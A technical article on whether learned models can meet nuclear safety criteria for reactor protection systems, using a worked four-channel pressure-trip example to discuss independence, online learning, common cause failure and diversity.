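# Machine learning and nuclear safety engineering: independence, defence in depth, verification and configuration control

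## Nuclear safety instrumentation and learned models: the background

Instrumentation and control comprises the sensors, logic, displays and actuation signals that people and automatic equipment use to monitor, control and shut down a nuclear power plant. The part that matters most for safety is small and, by the standards of modern computing, simple. It compares measurements with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down when enough of them are out of bounds. Regulators and standards bodies wrote the criteria for this equipment with two sorts of component in mind: hardware such as relays and amplifiers, and software that a programmer writes line by line. A learned model is a function whose parameters a computer set by training on data, so it fits neither category. Whether such a component can meet the criteria depends on what each one requires, which is easiest to see in a concrete protection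 system.

### Four channels and a vote

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps push water through the core at about 15.5 megapascals, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure gets too high, the vessel and piping that hold the water could fail, so high pressure automatically triggers a rapid shutdown, called a trip.

Suppose four channels, or redundant paths from sensor to trip signal, measure that pressure. In each channel, a transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical current, electronics turn the current into a value, and a comparator checks the value against a setpoint, here 16.5 megapascals. If the value exceeds the setpoint, the channel votes to trip. When two or more channels vote to trip, voting logic cuts the power to the devices that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within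 seconds. Each channel has its own power supply and cabinets, usually in a separate room. Engineers call the separated equipment that houses a channel a division.

A reactor trip requires two votes out of four because requiring only one would let a single faulty transmitter shut down a healthy plant, while requiring all four would let a single dead transmitter block a necessary shutdown. With two out of four, one false alarm does not trip the reactor, and if two channels are dead, the other two can still trip it. A technician can also take one channel out of service for testing, and the remaining three can still trip the reactor if one of them fails.

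The gain in reliability is large, on paper. Take a deliberately pessimistic round figure and let each channel have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the plant needs it. The system fails only if three or four channels fail together:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about four in a million, some 2,500 times lower than for a single channel. Engineers call this number the probability of failure on demand. Multiplying the channels' probabilities is valid only if the channels fail for unrelated reasons. If a technician enters the same wrong setpoint in all four, or all four run software with the same error, the chance of losing the whole system is the chance that this one mistake causes a failure.

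A learned model could be used in several places. It could be part of a channel, for instance to estimate the pressure from other measurements. It could read the gauges that show operators the four pressures. Or it could run on an office computer and find the calibration procedure that a technician then applies to the transmitters.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, repeats the legal definition of a protection system in use since 1971: all the devices and circuitry, from the sensors to the input terminals of the actuation devices, that generate the protective signals. In the example, the protection system includes the transmitters, the comparators and the voting logic, but not the rods. The wider term "safety system" covers whatever the plant relies on, during and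 after a design-basis event, to keep the coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a release that could harm people off the site. Design-basis events are the accidents and disturbances that the designers must show the plant can withstand.

### Safety-related, and everything else

US practice classifies nuclear plant equipment by its role in safety. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), a study led from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how this classification applies to digital equipment. A system is safety-related if the plant relies on it to prevent or limit the consequences of design-basis accidents. Its makers must develop, verify and maintain its hardware and software under an approved quality assurance programme. All other equipment is non-safety-related,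 and for most of it the only firm regulatory requirement is that it must not interfere with safety-related equipment.

Some non-safety equipment still matters to the plant's overall risk. It may help in a station blackout, or when the control rods fail to insert after a trip signal. The plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the probabilities of accident sequences, can identify such equipment, which may then receive special treatment that falls short of the full regime for safety equipment. This is called the graded approach. One scheme for it, in the software verification standard IEEE 1012, has four integrity levels. An applicant must choose a level based on the likelihood and consequence of a failure, and justify the choice. Level 4 corresponds to a nuclear safety-related system.

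The classification depends on the function, not the technology. The same neural network would have to meet level 4 requirements inside a pressure channel but hardly any in a tool that sorts maintenance tickets. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory report of 2023, *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concludes that the use case and the risk category of the affected equipment determine which regulatory requirements apply. Whether AI can meet nuclear standards can therefore be answered only for a specific function.

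### The rule texts

Seven texts contain most of the criteria. The first two are US law, in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). The other five come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Text | What it does |
|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix A | Sets general design criteria for US nuclear power plants. Criterion 21 demands protection systems of high functional reliability that operators can test. |
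| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Sets quality assurance criteria for safety-related items. Criterion III covers control of the design and of changes to it. |
| IEEE 603 | Gives functional and design criteria for the power, instrumentation and control parts of safety systems. |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Adds criteria for computers and software to those of IEEE 603. |
| IEC 61513 | Gives general requirements for complete instrumentation and control systems important to safety, over their whole life cycle. |
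| IEC 60880 | Gives requirements for software that performs functions in the IEC's highest safety category. |
| IAEA SSG-39 | Recommends how to design instrumentation and control so that it meets the agency's safety requirements. |

These texts differ in legal force. IEEE wrote IEEE 603 as a voluntary standard, but a US regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes the 1991 edition mandatory for applications filed since May 1999. Plants with construction permits issued between 1971 and May 1999 may instead follow an older standard, IEEE 279. A regulatory guide presents IEEE 7-4.3.2 as a method the NRC's staff will accept, but the guide binds a plant only if the owner commits to it during a review. The IEC and IAEA texts are binding where a national regulator adopts them.

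The US texts are also changing. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which has a clause on common cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks. In July 2026 it proposed a much broader package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The package would add an appendix of streamlined quality assurance criteria to Part 50, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, and the NRC presents the new standard as an option for licensees. The package was still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the first major reactor rule to become final under the same executive order covers applicants' use of data from government demonstration reactors.

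When a plant owner wants to replace analogue protection equipment with digital equipment, the usual route is a licence amendment request. The NRC's reviewers look at the architecture of the new system and check it, in Al Rashdan and colleagues' summary, against four design principles:

- redundancy, as with the four pressure channels
- independence, so that a failure in one channel or system cannot spread to another
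- deterministic behaviour, which the reviewers take to mean predictability and repeatability
- diversity and defence in depth, meaning different ways of doing the same job, and successive layers of protection that each hold if the one before fails

Redundancy gives a learned model no trouble, since anyone can install four copies of it. The difficulties start with the other principles.

### What training does, and what it leaves fixed

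Imagine a model that estimates the pressure in the example from two other measurements, x₁ and x₂:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are its parameters. A programmer could derive them from physics, or a training algorithm could fit them to recorded plant data. The algorithm computes the gap between the estimate and the true pressure, adjusts the parameters to shrink it, and repeats this many times. A neural network combines many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. It may have millions of parameters, and a reviewer who reads them all will still not know what the network will do with a new input. Networks for images usually have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out edges, shapes and larger features.

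Developers divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters, and validation data to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. They keep test data out of both steps and use them to measure how well the finished model does on new examples. Al Rashdan and colleagues put the test share at 10 to 20 per cent, with the rest often split 70/30 between training and validation. With 10,000 photographs of gauges and a 15 per cent test share, a developer would keep 1,500 for testing, train on 5,950 and validate on 2,550.

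"Validation" means different things in safety engineering and machine learning. In safety engineering, validation means checking that the finished system does what the plant needs in its real conditions, and verification means checking that a design output meets its specified requirements. Data scientists use a validation set during design, and testing a model on it is closer to a prototype trial than to an acceptance test, so it does neither of these jobs. A nuclear reviewer who is told that "the model passed validation" may therefore understand a far stronger claim than the one being made.

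Learned models also differ in whether they change after installation. A frozen model has parameters that do not change in service. Once trained, the example above is ordinary arithmetic with three fixed constants, and the same would be true with three million. Online learning changes the parameters while the model is in service, for example after every new reading, so the installed function is no longer the one that engineers tested. As a middle course, developers can retrain the model away from the plant, test the result and install it as a new frozen model. Only systems designed to keep learning in service do so, although people often say it of all machine learning. Several apparent conflicts with nuclear criteria depend solely on whether the model keeps learning in service.

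### The Idaho study

The most systematic comparison of learned models with US criteria for digital instrumentation is a study by Al Rashdan and colleagues for the Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability programme, which looks for ways to keep existing US reactors economical. The cover is dated September 2021, but the report number is from the 2023 series, and the laboratory appears to have posted the document only in 2024. The study covers computer vision models, which take images as input, and examines two cases.

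In the first, cameras read analogue gauges. Each US plant has several thousand analogue instruments, and staff spend many hours a day reading and logging them. The programme had built a model that can read a gauge from an oblique angle, which matters in a control room because no camera can face every dial squarely. In the study's scenario, cameras in the main control room take over a periodic check required by the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits and tests attached to its licence). For this check, operators confirm that the indications from all the redundant channels fall within an acceptable range.

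In the pressure example, suppose the true pressure is 15.5 megapascals and channel C has drifted, so its gauge shows 15.1. An operator who compares the four dials will notice. If the camera system misreads C's dial as 15.5, the drift stays hidden, and C will not vote to trip until the true pressure reaches about 16.9 megapascals. The camera system therefore weakens the trip logic even though it has no connection to it. A single camera system would also read all four dials.

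The second case is fire watch. When a plant takes a fire detection or suppression system out of service, or when welders are at work, someone has to inspect the area every 15 minutes (a "continuous" watch), every hour, or in some cases every six or twelve hours. A camera on a cart that staff wheel into place could do this, using a model that detects flames and smoke. Licensing is less demanding than for the gauges. For a plant under the older, deterministic fire rules, a single mobile unit would probably need only a safety evaluation on file and no prior NRC approval, according to the paper, while a larger deployment might need approval.

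The analysis, however, sets these gradations aside and assumes the worst case, in which the vision system replaces a safety-related or risk-significant system and must meet the full criteria. The study is useful because this assumption makes every criterion apply. The assumption is also stricter than the two cases warrant. Neither system would start a protective action, and according to the study, both would probably pose little risk to the plant, except perhaps where a deployment affects fire protection.

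Their summary is a table that crosses 11 characteristics of vision models with 19 considerations from the safety framework, and shades the cells where a characteristic may raise an issue. The characteristics are:

- open-source data and models
- frequent updates to those sources
- massive amounts of data
- periodic training
- probabilistic and stochastic behaviour
- a variety of performance metrics
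- designs that reviewers cannot comprehend
- inherited bias
- a non-systematic approach to design
- doubtful robustness to new conditions
- the need for special skills

The considerations include independence, defence in depth, common cause failure, verification, configuration control, traceability, repeatability, simplicity and trustworthiness. The grid has 209 cells.

A shaded cell marks an issue that a designer would have to address, not a failed criterion. For most of the issues, the authors suggest a remedy, such as keeping a controlled local copy of a public dataset. They ran no experiments and measured no failure rates for the purpose, and they caution that the document is not a licensing guideline. Open-source data features prominently in the list because the document concerns vision models, which at the time relied heavily on public image collections. A model that estimates pressure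 from a plant's own records would avoid that issue, but its inner workings would be just as hard for a reviewer to follow, and retraining it would raise the same questions.

### What plants use in 2026

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) describes several decades of machine learning research and development in the nuclear industry. Classic examples include neural networks for on-line condition monitoring and various learned methods for diagnosing faults and detecting anomalies. The new development in 2026 is the spread of assistants built on large language models.

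IEEE Spectrum, the institute's magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. <br>

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The magazine wrote of integrating AI into the reactors' "operations", meaning the business of running a plant, much of which is paperwork, rather than control of the plant. The same article adds that the language models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

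The most widely available of these tools is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. It launched in August with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the other finds relevant operating experience in the industry's records. Their retrieval models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. The pilot lasted six months, and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also describes a tool for finding documents and making better-informed decisions. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), presented to an NRC symposium in March,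 opens with a warning that all the screenshots show unverified output.

A competitor, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners for its own search and paperwork tools. Atomic Canyon's earlier product is in place at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where its installation was announced in November 2024. Communications of the ACM reported that its purpose there is also to cut document searches from hours to seconds. A troubleshooting assistant, which would work more closely with the equipment, is in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026.

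Probably no learned model performs a safety-related function at any nuclear plant, but the evidence is limited. The broadest source, the Oak Ridge *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, places all use of AI at nuclear plants in non-safety-related applications, but it dates from 2023. The IEEE Spectrum report is recent but covers only two families of language models in one country. Neither is a worldwide inventory. China has the most ambitious public plan. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a five-layer AI system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in July 2026 and intends for the control of reactors from design to decommissioning. No operating plant uses it yet.

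People in the US industry expect AI to stay out of operating decisions and reactor control, though no rule backs these forecasts. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, foresees no AI decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). A specialist cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) said much the same about letting AI take control of reactors.

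A tool that only gives advice can still affect all four pressure channels. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for the transmitters' calibration tolerance, and the assistant retrieves the figure for a similar transmitter from another supplier. The engineer copies it into the work order, and over the following weeks technicians apply it to channels A, B, C and D in turn. Unless someone checks the figure against the source document, the error reaches all four channels, even though the assistant is non-safety-related and has no cable to the protection system.

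## Independence between redundant channels

A wrong calibration tolerance can reach all four pressure channels through a technician's hands, with no cable between them. Nuclear engineers would call that a common cause failure. Independence is a narrower idea: it concerns a failure that starts in one piece of equipment and spreads to another. (The same word also describes verifiers who took no part in the design, which is a separate requirement.)

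### The single-failure criterion

The two-out-of-four vote protects the plant only if a fault in one channel does not spread to the others. General Design Criterion 21, as the NRC summarises it, therefore requires enough redundancy and independence to protect against single failures. That protection must normally hold even when some equipment is out of service.

Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still perform its function after any one failure inside it. IEEE 603 counts every failure that the first one causes as part of the same single failure. Al Rashdan and colleagues explain that the analysis must also assume that all undetectable failures are already present. A failure is undetectable if no operator can see it on a panel and no self-test catches it.

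With channel A out of service for testing, C and D can still trip the reactor if B's transmitter fails. But if B's fault also disables C, for example through a shared power supply, only D can vote, and the reactor will not trip.

A channel that contains a learned model can fail in ways that its self-tests do not detect. For example, a network that estimates pressure can return a plausible but wrong value while its processor, memory and power supply pass every test. An operator who compares the indications from four channels will probably notice the error if it occurs in one of them, but not if all four make the same error, because the indications will then agree.

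### Three paths, three kinds of independence

Al Rashdan and colleagues name three paths along which a failure must not spread:

- from one safety-related system to another
- between redundant parts of the same safety-related system, such as channels B and C
- from non-safety-related equipment to a safety-related system

The path from non-safety-related equipment matters most for machine learning at present, because that is where plants use it.

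Physical independence means separating divisions by distance or barriers, so that a fire or steam leak in one leaves the others working. Electrical independence means isolating their circuits, so that a short circuit or surge in one division cannot travel along a wire to another. The isolation devices count as part of the safety-related system and must be qualified as such. IEEE 384, which the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.75, contains the criteria for separating circuits and equipment.

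Communications independence became important when channels began to exchange digital messages. It requires that no message from outside a channel, and no missing message, harm the channel's safety function. The main US guidance was the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), usually called DI&C-ISG-04. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, the agency has since closed that document and moved its guidance into Regulatory Guide 1.152. However, the 2009 text explains the reasoning at more length.

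Two points in the guidance matter most. A channel should not depend on any information or resource from outside its own division to perform its safety function, and nothing from outside may inhibit or delay that function. Voting logic is an exception to the first point because it has to collect votes from every division. The binding requirement behind the guidance is the independence requirement in IEEE 603.

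### What carries over to a learned model

Like any other software, a neural network runs on a processor in a cabinet with a power supply, so engineers can put one copy in each of four rooms, feed each from its own battery and isolate its wiring. Al Rashdan and colleagues mention that water spray, steam and oil could blind the exposed lens of a camera-based system, but the remedy is still a physical barrier.

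The obstacles to independence are mostly cost and habit. Developers like to run several models on one server, but four copies of a model would all stop if that server failed. Al Rashdan and colleagues accept that a redundant vision model may cost too much, in which case operators would resume the task when the system fails. This seems fine for a gauge that someone reads once a day, provided the system alerts operators when it fails.

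What separation does not provide is statistical independence. Two failures X and Y are statistically independent if

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)

as the estimate of four in a million assumed. Four copies of one frozen network do not meet this condition. Their transmitters measure nearly the same pressure, so the copies receive nearly the same inputs and make the same mistakes. If the network reads too low in 1 per cent of the events that call for a trip, the chance of losing all four channels is close to 1 in 100, with every wall and isolator intact.

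A footnote in the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure. Failures that cascade from a single random fault are likely to occur during a plant's life, so the design basis has to cover them. NRC staff treat common cause failures from hidden design defects as beyond the design basis, and applicants can analyse their effects with best-estimate methods. An applicant who confuses the two may therefore address the wrong requirement.

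Al Rashdan and colleagues discuss shared training data and shared feature-extraction models under the heading of independence. Their concern is sound, but it belongs under common cause failure, because training two models on the same photographs does not let a fault in one spread to the other. The two topics are easy to confuse, partly because General Design Criterion 22 is titled "Protection system independence" but also calls for diversity.

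### A network that reads all four channels

Some designs create a path between channels. One example is a network that reads all four pressures and estimates each channel's reading from the others. In the simplest version, the estimate is the average of the other three. If the true pressure is 15.5 megapascals and channel C has drifted to 15.1, the estimate for C is 15.5, and the gap of 0.4 alerts a technician. This is very useful as a maintenance aid.

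Suppose a designer goes further and lets each channel compare the estimate, instead of its own reading, with the 16.5 setpoint. The pressure then rises to 16.7 while D's transmitter is stuck at 12.0.

| Channel | Own reading | Average of the other three | Vote on own reading | Vote on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.1 | trip | no trip |
| B | 16.7 | 15.1 | trip | no trip |
| C | 16.7 | 15.1 | trip | no trip |
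| D | 12.0 | 16.7 | no trip | trip |

Three channels would vote to trip if each used its own reading. With the averages, only D does, so the reactor keeps running until the true pressure reaches 18.75 megapascals, where the average is (2 × 18.75 + 12.0) / 3 = 16.5. The design fails the single-failure criterion because one dead transmitter has prevented three working channels from tripping the reactor, even though nothing is wrong with the cabinets, cables or isolators.

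If the other three channels use division D's pressure reading in their calculations, an error in that reading can change all three of their votes. Voting also combines information from all four divisions, but D contributes only a single yes or no. If D's vote is wrong, it adds or removes one vote, and the other three channels can still supply the two required.

A median would be unaffected by this fault, since the median of 16.7, 16.7 and 12.0 is 16.7. A trained network might behave like a median in some conditions and like an average in others. Its designers would have to show that no single bad input can pull down the other channels' estimates anywhere in the operating range, and even then each channel would depend on data from outside it.

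The NRC's 2009 guidance covers this case almost explicitly. It says that comparing sensors across divisions can yield useful information, but that the comparison "should not be executed within the safety system". The averaging design fails a more general test in the NRC's draft guidance for the newer edition of IEEE 603, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), which is that the capability to perform the safety function must not depend on the performance of any one channel.

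The obvious answer is to put the network outside the safety system. Each division sends the network a copy of its reading, and the network reports to a technician. Correction is slower this way, and C keeps voting late until someone recalibrates it. That is tolerable for a while, because A, B and D still trip the reactor at 16.5, and any two of them are enough.

Alternatively, each channel could have its own network that reads only measurements from its own division, such as temperatures and levels. This blocks the path between channels but reduces accuracy, since the best evidence about a pressure transmitter is usually another pressure transmitter in another division. It also makes the network part of the safety system. In the NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the draft of the current guide on digital devices, diagnostic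 software must have the same safety classification as the system it tests, unless physical, electrical and communication independence prevents its failures from affecting the safety function.

### Advice from outside the safety system

A non-safety-related model on a plant computer could predict how far each transmitter has drifted and send corrections directly to the channels, saving the technician a trip.

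Data can leave a safety system without much difficulty. A one-way link, or data diode, has a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre, a detector at the receiving end, and no hardware for sending anything back. The advisory model can read the four pressures through such links, and no fault in the model can travel back along them. The NRC regards a hardware-based one-way device as one acceptable way to keep unauthorised users from reaching safety-related systems electronically. However, a one-way link into the safety system would carry bad corrections as well as good ones.

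The NRC's 2009 guidance allows data to enter a division from outside, under tight restrictions. A separate communications processor handles the fixed-format messages and writes their contents to shared memory. The processor that runs the safety function reads from that memory, accepts no interrupts from outside its division, and must finish on time even if it cannot access the memory. The guidance lists twelve credible communication faults, including messages that arrive corrupted, late, repeated, out of order or fast enough to overwhelm the system.

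These precautions deal well with broken messages, but a learned model can also send a well-formed message containing a wrong number. If the message makes all four channels subtract 0.4 megapascals, they will trip at a true pressure of 16.9 megapascals, and no error-detecting code will catch the mistake. The broader rule covers this case because outside information must not inhibit or delay the safety function, whatever design or software error caused it. Faults in non-safety equipment also do not count as the "single failure" in the criterion, so the channels must withstand the wrong number and a failed transmitter at the same time.

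A designer could satisfy this rule by having each channel use the higher of its own reading and the model's estimate, so the estimate could never prevent a trip. With the trip point at 16.5, a channel reading 16.2 would vote to trip if the estimate were 16.6. If the estimate were missing or lower than the channel's reading, the channel would use its own reading and trip as before.

Because the same estimate goes to all four channels, one false high value shuts down a healthy plant. One such error every 10,000 hours would cause nearly one needless shutdown a year. The plant would gain little from the estimate, because its safety analysis could not take credit for data that the channels must be able to work without. The designer would also have to justify the extra complexity. Sharing the estimate seems a poor choice for a high-pressure trip, though perhaps less so where a late trip is much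 worse than a false one.

Showing the advice to an operator avoids the inward data link, but the operator may then act on the advice. Under the 2009 guidance, a non-safety workstation can send commands to safety-related equipment only through a priority module, a safety-related device that gives priority among competing commands to those leading to a safe state. The workstation cannot suppress a safety function, and it can bypass one only if the affected division has itself determined that the bypass is acceptable.

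Each command also requires two deliberate actions, such as a click and a confirmation. The NRC notes that the second action protects against spurious commands but not against operator error. An operator who believes a wrong recommendation will confirm the command, so the limits on what the workstation can do matter more than the second action.

### Four channels that learn from one feed

Online learning creates the most serious conflict with independence. Recall the simple estimator, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and suppose that each channel keeps adjusting b in service. Once a minute it moves b by 1 per cent of the gap between its estimate and a reference pressure:

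new b = old b + 0.01 × (reference − estimate)

All four channels take the reference from the same feed. One day the feed starts to read 1.0 megapascal too low. If the estimates were accurate before, then after n minutes every channel reads low by

1.0 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This comes to 0.63 megapascals 100 minutes into the fault and 0.95 megapascals after 300 minutes. By then, the reactor would not trip until the true pressure reached about 17.45 megapascals.

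The operators are unlikely to spot this by comparing channels, because the four indications agree. Disconnecting the feed stops the learning but leaves the wrong value of b in place, whereas a channel that only displayed the bad reference would recover as soon as the feed did.

Al Rashdan and colleagues advise designers to disable a model's online learning mode if data can corrupt the model in that mode, and to use only batch learning, in which developers train the model on a collected dataset. This advice applies to nearly all online learning, because bad data can degrade any model that updates in service unless something limits the change.

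The NRC's 2009 guidance supports the same conclusion, although it doesn't mention machine learning. Under the guidance, safety software should be protected from alteration while its division is operating. A workstation may change setpoints and other parameters under restrictions, but a physical disconnection or a hardwired lock must keep it from changing more than one division at a time. That restriction would prevent a feed from retraining four channels at once.

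Each channel could learn only from its own division's measurements, which would remove the shared feed and keep some of the benefit. But if the reference is then the channel's own transmitter, the model will learn to treat a slow drift in that transmitter as normal.

Designers could also cap the total change in b at 0.1 megapascals. The worst case would then be a trip at 16.6 megapascals, and lowering the setpoint to 16.4 would bring the worst case back to 16.5. The lower setpoint would reduce the 1.0 megapascal margin between normal pressure and the trip by a tenth, making needless shutdowns somewhat more likely. The parameters would still change in service, which is a separate design control problem.

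A frozen model avoids all this but goes out of date. Suppose the relation between the inputs and the pressure shifts by 0.01 megapascals a month, and engineers retrain the model at each refuelling, every 18 months. By the end of the cycle the estimate is off by 0.18 megapascals, and the setpoint must also allow for that error. In this example, freezing the model takes more margin than capped learning, but engineers can measure the error and plan for it. They can also install the retrained model in one division first and compare it with the other three before installing it there.

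## Common cause failure and diversity

A common cause failure is the failure of several redundant items from one shared cause. Identical software is the standard example, because all copies of a program reach the same faulty line of code at nearly the same moment. Similarly, once engineers install a retrained model in all four divisions, the four channels share every mistake it makes.

Hardware can also fail from a common cause, such as a bad batch of transmitters. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe such failures as a fact of life in existing plants, but add that they are often spread over time. If the transmitters from a bad batch fail over the course of a year, a technician will probably find the first one before the third fails. A software fault gives no such warning, because it does nothing until an input triggers it, and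 then every copy fails together.

In a frozen model, the equivalent of a faulty line of code is a range of inputs for which the answer is wrong. For example, a network might learn to estimate pressure from years of normal operation in which the pressure never went above 16.0 megapascals. If the pressure then rose to 16.8, the network's estimate might level off at 16.2, below the 16.5 setpoint. All four copies would then fail to trip the reactor, and their indications would agree.

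### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Take better channels than before, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on demand. If they fail independently, the chance that three or four fail together is

4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

or about 4 in a billion. Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that strike all the channels at once. With p as the failure probability of one channel, the chance of losing the system is roughly

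βp + 4 × ((1 − β)p)³

| β | Situation | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Channels fail independently | about 4 in a billion |
| 0.1 | One failure in ten is shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | Every failure is an error of the one model in all four channels | about 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 0.1, the shared term accounts for nearly all of the risk. Making each channel ten times better therefore makes the system only ten times better, whereas a system with independent channels would improve by a factor of 1,000. Adding a fifth channel would reduce the risk very little. The shared term would be as small as the independent one only if β were about 0.000004, or one shared failure in every 250,000 failures.

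Using identical models in all four channels sets a lower bound on β. If the model causes 0.0006 of a channel's 0.001 failure probability, and the transmitter, wiring and power supply cause the other 0.0004, then β is at least 0.6. The formula is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every channel or none. Analysts can estimate β for common hardware from failure records, but they have no good value for learned models, which have no record of service in protection systems.

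### What regulators ask for

US regulators have worried about common cause failure since early 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for it. Reviewers now use the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which treats common cause failures from hidden design defects as beyond the design basis. It lists three conditions that can make redundant divisions vulnerable: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies or interactions. Using copies of the same neural network in four redundant divisions meets the first two conditions.

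The guidance follows a four-point policy, under which an applicant must:

1. assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk warrants
2. analyse each postulated common cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both
3. show that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk
4. provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that the same failure is unlikely to disable, or justify another approach

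The applicant does not need to know β for the second point. In Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303, 1994), the analyst assumes that the common failure happens and then looks for the parts of the design that need more protection. For the pressure trip, the analyst would assume that all four channels miss the high pressure and ask what else would shut the reactor down. This approach suits learned models rather well because it does not depend on an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

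An applicant can also try to remove a common cause failure from the analysis. One way is testing, but the NRC expects tests of every possible combination and sequence of inputs. For a network with no memory and two inputs, each digitised to 4,096 levels, that means about 17 million cases, which a computer can run in minutes. With four inputs there are about 280 trillion cases, which would take nearly nine years at a million cases a second. A camera image has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The tester also needs to know the right answer in every case, and if another method can calculate those answers, the model may not be needed.

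The other main way to guard against common cause failure is diversity, which means performing the same function in different ways so that one fault is unlikely to defeat them all. Each diverse part must be able to do the whole job alone. The parts must not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, if losing them could defeat the safety function. Nor must they share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect more than one part. The software that labels the data and trains the models seems to be such a tool. If a labelling script records pressures in the wrong units, every model trained on its output will learn the error.

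Diversity costs money, and the NRC no longer insists on it in every case. In May 2023 the Commission approved a policy that lets applicants use risk analysis to justify leaving out a diverse automatic system. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation*, argue for this kind of approach. They object to bounding analyses that assume a digital system is certain to fail, because these hide the safety a plant gains from digital systems. They modelled four-division protection systems based on the Korean APR-1400 reactor and found a fairly low probability of failure from shared software faults.

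Their case study, however, covers conventional software. When test data are scarce, their method uses techniques from human reliability analysis, the study of how often people make mistakes. That makes sense for code that people write, but many of a learned model's errors come from its data rather than from a programmer's mistakes.

Regulators in several countries have been working on a common position through the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD whose technical work does not bind any regulator. Garcia, in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, describes the framework that his task group has drawn from this work. Where a design must prevent or mitigate common cause failures from systematic faults, the framework makes diversity the primary means of doing so. It counts supporting data as software and also covers the tools used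 for design and maintenance. Although it doesn't mention machine learning, its scope would therefore include a neural network's parameters, and probably its training data and training software.

### Six kinds of diversity

NUREG/CR-6303 distinguishes six kinds of diversity. A pressure trip or a fire watch could use each of them:

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who do the work | Two teams that do not confer |
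| Design | The approach to the problem | A neural network and an analogue comparator |
| Software | The program | Two networks with different architectures |
| Equipment | The make or type of device | Cameras from two manufacturers |
| Functional | The action that protects the plant | Dropping control rods and injecting boron |
| Signal | The quantity that the sensors measure | Coolant pressure and steam generator water level |

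Counting the kinds of diversity in a system does not reliably measure how diverse it is. A later NRC report describes a method for quantifying diversity, but the NRC warns that the method has not been benchmarked and should not be the sole basis for a claim. Two neural networks can differ in architecture, development team and processor, which covers three of the six kinds of diversity, and still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data.

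### Hard inputs defeat separate versions

Before learned models, engineers applied a similar idea to ordinary software with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models why the programs may fail together even if the teams never communicate.

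Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if someone picks the version at random from all those that teams might write. The chance that one version fails on a random demand is the average of θ over all demands. Two versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all demands

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

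If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The variance across inputs adds to this unless all inputs are equally hard, so the versions nearly always fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

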